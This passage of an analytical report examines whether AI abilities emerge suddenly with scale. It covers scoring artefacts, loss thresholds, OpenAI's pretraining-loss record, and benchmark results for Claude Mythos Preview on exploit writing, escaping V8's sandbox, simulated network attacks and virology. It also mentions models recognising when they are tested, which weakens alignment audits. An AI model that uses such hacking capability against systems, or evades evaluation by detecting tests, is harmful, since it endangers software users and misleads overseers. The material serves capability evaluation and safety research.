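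The Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues used to make LaMDA's jumps disappear, has a similar weakness. It adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. On a question with four options, a model that assigns 100% probability to an option picked at random will average 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% will score 0.75, which is twice as good even though it is no better at identifying the right answer. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement may have come from reduced overconfidence in this way.

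Researchers also disagree about whether giving partial credit removes the jumps. Wei's team rescored three tasks with standard measures that reward partly correct text, and the jumps remained. The 2023 paper replies that two of these measures, BLEU and ROUGE, are very sensitive to small changes in the error rate because they reward matching runs of words.

A more practical objection is that, for some tasks, only complete success counts. An exploit, a program that takes advantage of a security flaw, may need an exact memory address to work. If one digit is wrong, the target program will probably just crash. An attacker gains little from an exploit that is 90% correct, so an all-or-nothing score is a reasonable measure of the danger, even if it also creates the jump. Havlík argues more generally that whether emergence is a mirage depends partly on how well a score reflects real mastery of the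 task, not just on the score's mathematical form.

This objection is a better argument against dismissing jumps than against trying to foresee them. If an exploit fails because of one wrong digit, a tester who counts wrong digits can see that the next model may succeed. A nearly working exploit could also save a skilled human most of the work, so attacks are not always all-or-nothing. It seems sensible for a developer to record both the exact score, to judge the present danger, and the finer score, for warning.

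Krakauer and colleagues object to the word "emergence" for a different reason. They argue that in physics and biology it means a system has reorganised in a way that allows a new and simpler description of its behaviour. A sharp rise in test scores isn't evidence of such a reorganisation, and a researcher would have to look inside the network to find that evidence.

### Plotting ability against loss instead of size

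Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, questioned whether size was the right thing to plot. They trained more than 30 models with the same architecture, tokenizer and mixture of English and Chinese text. The three main models had 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. The researchers saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens and ran the copies on 12 tests. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on different amounts of text.

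Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, every model scored no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores began to rise. Those four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

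The threshold remained when the team scored the two exams with smoother measures. The probability that the model gave to the right answer also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score improved before that, but it got no better than 0.75, the score of a model that gives every option the same probability.

If a developer keeps the amount of training text fixed, loss falls steadily as models get larger, and a threshold in loss will look like a threshold in size. With more text, a smaller model can reach the same loss, which would explain why the sizes at which abilities appear have kept shifting. Du and colleagues point out that Meta's LLaMA-13B, trained on more tokens and better-filtered text, beat GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute and about a thirteenth of the parameters. Similarly, in the 2022 survey, the PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat guessing on 14 BIG-Bench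 tasks where larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models, trained with more compute, did not. Loss may not fully explain that result, since PaLM's training data also contained more code and more languages.

Performance only begins to climb at a loss of 2.2, though, and it climbs gradually. A developer who tested copies of the model frequently during training would see the ability begin to grow well before it became strong. The 2.2 threshold also applies only to this experiment, because losses are not directly comparable between models whose training text is different or is divided into tokens differently. No one knows why four rather different tests should share a threshold, though the researchers suggest that these tests are simply harder than the other eight.

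*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports the same pattern on a much smaller scale, in networks that learned to recall sequences from earlier in their input. Larger networks learned each part of the task after fewer training examples, but networks of different sizes learned it at about the same loss. They learned one part at a loss of around 0.065 and another at slightly over 0.1. The only clear exception was the smallest network, which learned the first of these at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others did.

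### Repeating the same training run

Most studies of model size train only one model at each size. But training involves chance, because the parameters start at random values and the examples come in a random order. A number called the seed determines both. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained hundreds of otherwise identical models from different seeds to see how much the results varied.

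In one experiment, researchers trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits, using 200 random seeds at each network size. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some networks solving most of the longer problems and others almost none. As the networks got larger, the most common result jumped from low to high at a particular size, while the average score and the share of successful runs rose more gradually.

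Anyone who trains only one network at each size can therefore see a jump that is due more to luck than to size. Suppose a small model has a 30% chance of learning a skill and a larger one has a 60% chance. With one run of each, there is a 42% chance that only the larger model learns it, which looks like an emergent ability. There is a 28% chance that neither does and an 18% chance that both do. In the remaining 12% of cases, only the smaller model learns the skill, so it seems to disappear with size. The researchers saw this kind of variety in a counting task with 250 seeds. Plotted across sizes, the results for one seed showed an abrupt jump, while those for another formed almost a straight line.

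Increasing size did produce one truly sudden change. Single-layer networks never managed 40-digit addition at any width tested. When the researchers added layers instead, some runs first succeeded at three layers, and the results immediately split into two clusters. This looks like a minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at a much larger size, so a study with one run per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

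Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so the team started from Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models from Alibaba. They replaced part of the final layers with random values, then trained the model further on a mixture of news articles and MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. With the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored close to zero because the models didn't answer in the required format. With 10% MMLU questions, some runs scored near zero and the others scored 25% or more. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around the level of guessing or better.

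The larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached that level in every run with only 10% MMLU questions. However, the researchers trained it for five passes over the data and the smaller model for two, so size may not explain the whole difference. The skill was also modest, since the two clusters differed mainly in whether the model had learned to answer with one of the options. Du's results suggest that format doesn't fully explain the late rise on MMLU, because a reading test with a similar format improved from the start.

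The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the test answers, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause them. In some cases, this measure revealed clusters that accuracy had hidden. The models' overall training loss, by contrast, formed a single smooth peak. This is a problem for the idea that loss determines ability, because two runs can have almost the same overall loss while only one has learned the skill. A developer therefore could not rely on overall loss to tell whether a run had learned it.

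Average scores can also jump. In a third experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions, and the researchers varied how much of the training data pointed to the correct grammatical rule. When that share reached 10%, the average score on new sentences rose from almost nothing to about 80%. Some runs had learned the correct rule, and others had learned a simpler, wrong one. Model size was held fixed, so the jump came from the change in the data.

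It is unclear how much luck matters for the largest models. The Qwen result suggests that runs become more consistent once a model is comfortably large enough for a skill. But a frontier model is probably only just large enough for some abilities, and those are the ones that matter when a developer wants to know whether the next model will cross a threshold.

### Coding and security tasks

Most of these experiments used arithmetic, grammar or exam questions, but BIG-Bench included some programming. In 2022, performance on some tasks, including debugging and describing lines of code, first rose above chance with PaLM. No model in any of the families beat chance on two harder tasks, program synthesis and a Python programming challenge. Wei's team named such tasks as good candidates for future emergence. Models have since become good at programming, but their developers changed the training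 data and post-training as well as the amount of compute, so this progress doesn't show what size alone would have done.

*Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) describes how to test properly for sudden gains in coding ability. The models must differ only in size, and any jump in performance is specific to the combination of model family, task, scoring rule and prompt. A family that seems to jump under one prompt might improve steadily under another.

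Steele and Katz (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, used a task closer to security. Each model read invented documents about a person or company and had up to 50 guesses at a password-like string. In the harder version, it had to combine facts from different places, such as a relative's name and that relative's year of birth. The four models came from different families or generations, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of size. Meta's LLaMA-3, with 8 billion parameters, solved 5 of the 15 harder problems, while the older but larger LLaMA-2, with 13 billion, solved one.

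How the researchers ran the models mattered even more. When they split the work between three agents, one to extract facts, one to form theories and one to produce guesses, the same LLaMA-3 model solved 12 of the 15 problems instead of 5, with no change in training compute. With so few problems, the difference could be due to chance, but Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, gives a probability of about 2.5% that a difference this large would arise by luck. The paper reports less than 0.1%, but that figure appears to come from comparing the agents with a simple rule-based program. Steele and Katz also estimate that the ability has a threshold at about 50 billion parameters in use per token. They call this estimate highly speculative because it depends on a single result for a larger model, taken from earlier literature.

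The running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, described in the previous section, is a better guide to how model size affects performance on long tasks, but keeping a running total is very different from breaking into a network.

### From small families to frontier models

A family of models can isolate the effect of scale, but applying the results to current models means extrapolating a long way. The largest known training run used about 200 times as much compute as the largest model in the 2022 survey (2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and about 1,000 times as much as the largest in Du's experiments (about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP). A skill that improved smoothly across the smaller range could still have a threshold at a larger scale, and a threshold at small scale doesn't mean that there will be more.

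Post-training makes the extrapolation harder because it can change the model size at which a capability appears. Wei and colleagues report that training models to follow written instructions at first seemed to help only those with about 68 billion parameters or more. Other researchers soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. OpenAI then used human feedback to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and people preferred its answers to those of much larger models. Testing only a family of base models would have given a misleading idea of the size needed to follow instructions.

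To find out whether ten times the compute causes a jump in hacking ability, a developer would have to train models of several sizes with its full recipe, including reinforcement learning, and then test them all on the same long attacks. Training three more models at a third, a tenth and a thirtieth of the largest model's compute would add less than half to the cost of the largest. Training the largest model with five different seeds would cost five times as much as training it once, so the effect of chance at that scale will be much harder to measure than the effect of size.

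## What OpenAI's loss records show across model generations

Experiments with small models can hold the training recipe fixed, but they stop far short of the frontier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported the pretraining loss of its base models from GPT-3.5 onwards, including an internal model. The record reaches the frontier, but the models differ in more than size, and he gave no compute figures for any of them.

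OpenAI measured the loss, which Pachocki calls log-perplexity, on code from its own codebase that it had held out of training. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes the test set as a fixed snapshot, so every model had to predict the same code. Pachocki left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because, given what they trained on, their skill at predicting code is a poor guide to their general ability. He linked these levels of loss to new abilities:

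| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct next token | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | above 45% | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model he doesn't name | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
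| Future models | 0.68 to 0.7 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

The probabilities are geometric averages calculated from the losses. Pachocki thinks pretraining creates abilities that stay latent until prompting, further training or reinforcement learning draws them out.

Pachocki's clearest example of a jump is in mathematics. For more than a year, OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems, which nobody is known to have solved. When it upgraded to the model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions began to appear one after another. The type of test hadn't changed, so it doesn't explain the jump. But Pachocki doesn't say how many problems the earlier models solved, or whether the new model also had better post-training or more time to work on each problem.

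### How much a fall of 0.15 means

The loss fell by 0.15 between GPT-4 and the model at 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a model with loss L gives the correct next token a typical probability of e^(−L). Over a typical 100-token passage of this code, the improvement multiplies to e^(0.15 × 100), or e^15, so the newer model assigns the passage a probability about 3.3 million times higher than GPT-4 did.

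The ratio is large because a modest gain on each token multiplies over 100 tokens, as with the long chains of steps described earlier. GPT-4 would give such a passage a probability of about 3 in 10⁴⁰, and the newer model about 1 in 10³³, so neither could reproduce it by guessing.

The average over the whole test set also can't show which tokens the model got better at predicting. Many tokens in code are easy to predict, such as a closing bracket or the second use of a variable's name. If the whole improvement came from the hardest tenth of the tokens, the loss on those would fall by 1.5, and the model would typically give each of them about 4.5 times as much probability. Predicting some of those tokens may require understanding what the program does, which a hacker also needs to understand.

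The fall in loss also can't be converted directly into compute, because the conversion depends on the floor (E in the earlier loss formula), and Pachocki says that OpenAI doesn't know it for this code. The next table shows the conversion for four possible floors, assuming that ten times the effective compute removes 34% of the reducible loss, the figure the corrected Chinchilla constants gave for a smaller model and a different dataset.

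| Assumed floor | Increase in effective compute, 0.91 → 0.76 | Increase in effective compute, 0.76 → 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.5 | 12 times | 6 times |
| 0.6 | 39 times | 24 times |
| 0.65 | 120 times | 270 times |

A loss floor of zero would mean a model could predict every token of the code with certainty, which OpenAI doesn't expect. If the floor is 0.5, all the progress since GPT-4 corresponds to roughly one tenfold increase in effective compute. If it is 0.65, that progress corresponds to more than two tenfold increases, and reducing the loss by another 0.07 would take a larger increase than the last 0.15 did. Pachocki expects that near the floor, smaller falls in loss will bring larger gains in intelligence.

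### A flat stretch and then a rapid fall

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted the losses by release date and fitted two straight lines. Until February 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After that it fell by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. The series covers only 13 models, and the faster stretch lasts less than a year.

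The slow early rate of 0.022 a year is an average of two very different periods. The loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which would have taken more than three and a half years at that rate. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, and started to improve again with GPT-5.3.

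OpenAI's models became far more capable during those three years. thezvi concludes that the progress came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. If so, much of the recent history of AI is missing from the loss record. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, greatly increases what the model can do but doesn't reduce its loss.

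Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the new figures as evidence against one reading of the flat stretch, that further pretraining had stopped improving models. The 2026 fall in loss is hard to explain if that reading is right, unless the measurement is flawed.

Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute. He attributes a smaller share to automation, though he says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. He doesn't separate the effects of research and compute, so even if the lower loss caused the new abilities, one couldn't tell from the record how much of the improvement came from bigger training runs.

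### The match with OpenAI's cyber designations

The timing of OpenAI's safety decisions seems to fit the curve. In February 2026, the month of the break in METR's fit, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and, as a precaution, treated it as High in cybersecurity, which it had not done for any earlier model. In September, after seven months of rapidly falling loss, it announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the first of its models to do so.

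The loss levels fit Pachocki's account less well than the dates do. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, has said that a Microsoft model with a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set is "in the same ballpark" as GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from the middle of 2026. If OpenAI's losses fell steadily from GPT-5.3 onwards, GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's first High model, must have had a higher loss than Sol, clearly above 0.8. Pachocki, however, associates the transformative cyber abilities with losses below 0.8. He could reply that High is a lower bar than transformative.

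GPT-5.6 Sol was already good at hacking, however. OpenAI tested it and Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working exploits. Sol scored 78.5%, and Astra, tested without its production safeguards, scored 100%. At METR's rate, a model released three months after Sol would have a loss of about 0.78, so Astra was probably below the 0.8 line. But Sol was only close to the line, so on this test at least, most of the ability appeared before the loss fell to the level that is supposed to explain it.

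ExploitBench may understate the difference between the two models, because Astra couldn't score above 100%. It scored only 42.4% on ExploitGym, a similar test. Both tests use known flaws, whereas OpenAI's Critical threshold is mainly about finding unreported ones in well-defended systems. A model could abruptly get better at finding unreported flaws even if it improved only gradually on known ones.

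The comparison may also mix two product lines. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work. If the names already marked this distinction in the summer, some of the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra comes from comparing a cheaper model with a more expensive one.

### GPT-4.5 had a low loss and no dangerous jump

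GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, comes close to a direct test of what more pretraining does without the newer kinds of post-training. Epoch AI's estimates of its training compute range from 3 to 27 times GPT-4's. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It’s OpenAI’s Biggest Bet Yet* quotes the system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the model. In it, OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its largest and most knowledgeable model but wrote that it "does not introduce net-new frontier capabilities". On some benchmarks, GPT-4.5 did worse than models released months earlier.

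In the original system card, OpenAI also claimed that GPT-4.5 was more than ten times as computationally efficient as GPT-4, but it later removed the claim. If the claim was right and referred to training, GPT-4.5 had at least 30 times GPT-4's effective compute, and perhaps 270 times. Even so, OpenAI didn't treat a model as High in cybersecurity until a year later.

The loss record suggests that the extra compute did improve the base model. According to thezvi, GPT-4.5's loss was similar to that of GPT-5.5, an April 2026 model that OpenAI describes as built on a new base model. The two models had very different abilities. In *GPT-5.5*, thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee who said that several researchers had given GPT-5.5 only a rough idea for an algorithm, let it run experiments overnight and found completed results in the morning. OpenAI described the model as especially strong at coding and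 using a computer over many steps.

So a low loss is not sufficient for these abilities. If the loss fell between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5, then GPT-5.3 was worse than GPT-4.5 at predicting OpenAI's code, yet OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, not GPT-4.5, as High. GPT-5 also beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks with less training compute, and if its loss was near GPT-5.2's, it did so with a weaker base model too.

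This is compatible with Pachocki's theory, because he claims only that pretraining creates latent abilities. GPT-4.5's base model may have had abilities that nobody drew out. OpenAI could check by giving that base model the same post-training as GPT-5.5 and running both through the same hacking tests. If GPT-4.5 caught up, a low loss would be nearly sufficient for a developer with good post-training to reach that level of hacking ability. If it stayed far behind, the two base models would have to differ in some important way that the loss doesn't measure. Neither result would show whether a low loss is *necessary*. To test that, OpenAI would have to give GPT-4's base model the same post-training and hacking tests.

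Cost may explain part of the gap. The Algorithmic Bridge described GPT-4.5 as slow and 10 to 25 times as expensive as its predecessor, while GPT-5.5 produced each token as quickly as the model before it. Reinforcement learning requires a model to attempt an enormous number of tasks, so the same budget buys less training for an expensive model. A developer that reaches the same loss with a cheaper model can afford much more post-training, and longer runs for its users. On this view, the important change between early 2025 and 2026 was that a base model of GPT-4.5's quality became cheap to use.

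OpenAI reached a low loss with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, then went back to base models with a higher loss and did not return to the earlier level until about April 2026. Some of the fall after February 2026 was therefore a return to a loss OpenAI had already reached. A chart of the lowest loss so far would show a less dramatic break in the trend than METR's fit, which treats all the releases as one sequence. It would also suggest that OpenAI could have had a lower loss throughout 2025 if it had been willing to pay for it.

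### Doubts about the measurement

Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how the tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, splits the text. thezvi worries that OpenAI may not have corrected for the switch to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and GPT-4 averages a loss of 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If the new tokenizer divides the same file into 950 longer tokens, an equally good model will have the same total loss but an average of 0.96 per token, which will make it look worse than GPT-4.

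In this example, a new model with a loss of 0.91 per token would be 5% better than GPT-4, but the chart would show no change. Some of the long flat stretch could therefore hide real improvement. The fall in 2026 is harder to attribute to the tokenizer, since it came long after GPT-4o. Another change of tokenizer could have caused it, but nobody has reported one.

Suleyman suggests that companies with different tokenizers report bits per byte instead. This measure divides the total loss, converted to bits, by the file's size in bytes. If the file in the example has 4,000 bytes, both models score 0.33 bits per byte, as they should.

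Another problem is that OpenAI has only a small amount of held-out code, which thezvi says the company admits. The narrowness of the test set is probably a bigger concern than chance, because every model predicts the same code and much of the random error cancels out when the models are compared. OpenAI's researchers have also been using this dataset as their main guide to progress, so they may have gradually chosen methods that suit it particularly well, even if no model trained on it.

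Changes in the training data could have a similar effect. Pachocki left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because the training data affects how well code prediction reflects general ability. This also applies to later models, though less strongly. If OpenAI used more code in its 2026 training runs, the loss on code would fall faster than the loss on ordinary text. The extra code could also improve hacking ability, but that gain would come from the data, not from compute.

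According to thezvi, Ord has a more general concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi thinks this is unlikely but possible. OpenAI could best address the concern by publishing the same models' losses on a second dataset, such as general text, in bits per byte. If the improvement in pretraining is real, those losses should show the same flat stretch and the same fall.

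PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind say a low perplexity score doesn't prove accuracy. A model that has learned to predict a common mistake will have a lower loss on text that contains the mistake. Pachocki accepts that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about, but he defends it because research teams have worked to lower it for years and have kept getting more capable models as a result.

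The only figure from another company is the loss of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 base model. Suleyman says this is directly comparable with the losses of OpenAI's models because MAI-2 uses the same tokenizer and OpenAI gave Microsoft permission to use its test set. The comparison may still favour OpenAI if its training data contains code that resembles its own codebase, in which case MAI-2 is slightly better than its loss would indicate.

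MAI-2 could be a useful test of Pachocki's theory. If loss largely determines what a model can do after good post-training, then MAI-2 with good post-training should be about as good at hacking as GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 78.5% on ExploitBench. A much lower score could result from weaker post-training at Microsoft or from something about the base model that loss doesn't measure. A similar score would be strong evidence for the theory, because two companies would have independently reached the same ability at the same loss.

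### Levels named afterwards, and one named in advance

Pachocki matched levels of loss to abilities after the abilities had appeared, and he says nobody could have predicted the loss at which each would appear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, made the same observation in response to the chart. Matching them afterward weakens the evidence a good deal. OpenAI's best models have improved in many ways at once, so any ability that appeared in 2026 will line up with some point on a falling loss curve. The abilities might line up just as well with a chart of OpenAI's spending. thezvi asks how much of the correlation exists only because everything keeps improving over time.

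Du and colleagues had a much better basis for their loss threshold because they tested many saved copies of models trained on the same data. OpenAI could do something similar with saved copies of its recent base models. If mathematical ability appeared at a loss of about 0.76 in several training runs of different sizes, that would be evidence of a threshold. With only one run, 0.76 may just be the loss the model happened to have when OpenAI first tested it.

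The range from 0.68 to 0.7 is different because Pachocki named it in advance. He expects further transformative abilities there, extrapolating from recent progress. If OpenAI's loss keeps falling at the rate Cotra and colleagues found for 2026, it will drop from 0.76 to this range in about five or six months. At the earlier rate, this would take around three years. OpenAI may already be part of the way there, since thezvi notes that the internal model's loss is some distance below GPT-6.2's.

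However, this forecast of ability is almost impossible to get wrong. Pachocki says he doesn't know what the new abilities will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. Some impressive new ability is likely to appear in any six months of rapid progress, and OpenAI could attribute it to the lower loss. Pachocki is a little more specific about deep learning research, where he thinks a rush of discoveries like the one in mathematics is conceivable as soon as 2027, but he doesn't tie this to a level of loss.

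His warnings about safety testing are easier to check. He expects that in the same range, the main methods for auditing a model's alignment will work less well and models will more often recognise that they are being tested or trained. Developers already measure both, so they could record today's results and compare them with those of the next models. He also uses these warnings to argue for common limits on development based partly on perplexity. But under a limit based on perplexity alone, GPT-4.5 would have counted as about as dangerous as GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.2 as hardly more dangerous than GPT-4.

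## Claude Mythos Preview compared with its predecessor in three danger areas

OpenAI's loss records cover many models but include few matched tests of their capabilities. Anthropic hasn't published the loss or training compute of Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026, but the company and several outside groups ran many of the same tests on it and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model covers cybersecurity, biology and AI research, so readers can check whether a model that improves suddenly in one danger area also does so in the others.

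Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available, largely because of its hacking ability. Instead, it gave access to organisations that maintain important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws first.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview from the much stronger "April" version that Glasswing partners received. Some published tests used the early version.

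### Turning known flaws into attacks

Opus 4.6 could already find flaws in software, but it was poor at writing exploits for them. The largest test of exploit writing is *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), which uses 898 flaws that developers have since fixed. Of these, 520 were in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript) and 193 in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system).

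For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a description and an input that triggers the flaw. It has one attempt, lasting up to two hours, to run code with privileges it shouldn't have, and it proves success by retrieving a secret. An AI judge then checks that it used the intended flaw. These are the numbers of successes:

| | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
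| Ordinary programs | 12 | 38 | 71 | 107 |
| V8 | 2 | 15 | 27 | 38 |
| Linux kernel | 1 | 1 | 22 | 12 |
| Total, defences off | 15 | 54 | 120 | 157 |
| Total, standard defences on | 0 | 3 | 21 | 45 |

For the last row, Wang and colleagues switched on protections that most real systems have and retested only the flaws each model had already exploited. More than two-thirds of Mythos Preview's exploits stopped working. In a separate test with six hours per flaw, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview kept succeeding on new flaws well past two hours.

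University researchers designed the test, with feedback from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but Anthropic ran the trials of both Claude models in the table. Wang's team reports that Mythos Preview got some extra instructions, but Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in an Anthropic post, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, that every model got the same prompt.

The judging was also slightly more lenient for these two models. For most models, a human decided when two AI judges disagreed, but in the trials that Anthropic ran, Claude was the only judge. When the researchers compared Claude's verdicts with human experts' verdicts, they found that it had wrongly accepted 2 of the 28 exploits that used a different flaw. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes shouldn't count, which hardly affects a tenfold gap.

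The scores also reflect how long each model kept trying. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released after Opus 4.6, succeeded on only seven flaws. It often gave up after deciding that a flaw was impossible to exploit, and it spent an average of 14 minutes on each, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6 and 102 for Mythos Preview.

Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, used only 41 flaws, all in V8, but left the normal defences on. The model sees the patch that fixed the flaw and has 300 turns, each consisting of some thinking and one use of a tool. Software checks automatically for 16 abilities on the way to full control, grouped into five stages. Lee and Brumley's results include Opus 4.7 but not Opus 4.6. The table gives the number of flaws on which each model reached each stage at least once in three runs:

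| Stage | Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the flawed code | 41 | 41 |
| Triggers the flaw | 24 | 37 |
| Gains some control inside V8's sandbox | 12 | 35 |
| Gains access outside the sandbox | 0 | 21 |
| Runs code of its own choosing | 0 | 18 |

The sandbox is a barrier meant to stop a flaw in V8 from giving an attacker access to the rest of the program. Mythos Preview got past it on 21 of the 35 flaws where it had gained control inside, or 60%. Opus 4.7 gained control inside on 12 flaws and got past the sandbox on none of them. If Opus 4.7 had the same 60% success rate, the chance of 12 failures would have been about 1 in 60,000. A small improvement at every stage wouldn't produce this pattern. Opus 4.7 seems to have lacked something it needed to get out of the sandbox, as in the earlier example of a 32-step task with one missing skill. But getting out may take many small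 steps, so this doesn't prove that a single new skill appeared.

In a second set of runs, the testing software also prompted the model to keep going or to wrap up, and Mythos Preview reached full code execution on 16 flaws, compared with 18 in the first set. Cheng and colleagues combine the two sets and report 21 of 41 flaws. The model must therefore have succeeded on 13 flaws in both sets and on eight in only one, so luck clearly plays some part. But no other model reached full code execution on any flaw in either set. Outside these two sets, the best result was two flaws, by a model using specialised software around it. Anthropic ran the Claude models here as well, but Lee and Brumley checked the transcripts.

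The most widely quoted result comes from *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a post that Anthropic published on the day of the announcement. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox 147 that Mozilla then fixed. When asked to exploit them, Opus 4.6 succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more cases. The system card describes a test of 250 trials, and if the 181 exploits came from those trials, the success rate was 72%.

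The 72% success rate applies only to Firefox's JavaScript engine, tested without the outer layers of protection around it, so it doesn't show how often Mythos Preview could break into the full browser. Almost all of the 181 successes relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models. It exploited four distinct flaws in all, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. The Firefox result is therefore good evidence of reliability, but ExploitGym gives more information about the range of flaws the model can exploit.

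### Attacks on simulated networks

An exploit is usually only one part of an attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out a long attack on a simulated network. Its main simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview finished the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done even once. The completion rate rose from 0% to 30%, while the average share of steps completed rose from 50% (16 steps) for Opus 4.6 to 69% (22 steps) for Mythos Preview. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and the model was still improving as it approached that limit.

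Mythos Preview failed AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The model got stuck in the simulation's ordinary IT sections, so the failure showed little about how well it could attack industrial equipment.

AISI then received a newer version and published the results in May. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10.

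Ten attempts is a small sample. By Fisher's exact test, two equally good versions would get results at least as far apart as 3 and 6 successes out of 10 more than a third of the time, and at least as far apart as 0 and 3 about a fifth of the time. The newer version was probably better, since it improved on both simulations, but it may not have been twice as good.

Both simulations are also easier than a real attack on a well-run company. The model starts with access to the network, nobody defends the network, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks on its own, but AISI can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones. Anthropic also reports a separate outside test in which an early version of the model failed to find any new way to escape a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

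### Biology

The biology scores rose much less. Anthropic sets a level for each test at which it considers the result notable, and it reports each model's highest score across several saved versions:

| Test | Notable level | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | above 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Second long virology task | above 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.483 | 0.574 |

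On the first task, Mythos Preview crossed the notable level by gaining two hundredths of a point, as the invented model Cedar did in the first section. On the image questions, Opus 4.6 already scored more than twice as high as the experts. Mythos Preview did slightly worse than Opus 4.6 on a test of evading DNA suppliers' safety checks.

Trials with people give a better idea of what the model adds in practice. In one, biologists without a weapons background had up to 16 hours to write a laboratory plan for a difficult task, and graders looked for 18 kinds of mistake that would make the plan fail. Plans written with Mythos Preview contained 4.3 of these on average, about a third fewer than the 6.6 for Opus 4.6 but still well above the 1.8 that Anthropic would have considered notable.

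The trial was small, with 12 people using Mythos Preview and 10 using Opus 4.6. An earlier group using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 mistakes, fewer than the Opus 4.6 group. Differences of about one mistake may therefore reflect the participants or the conditions (the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three).

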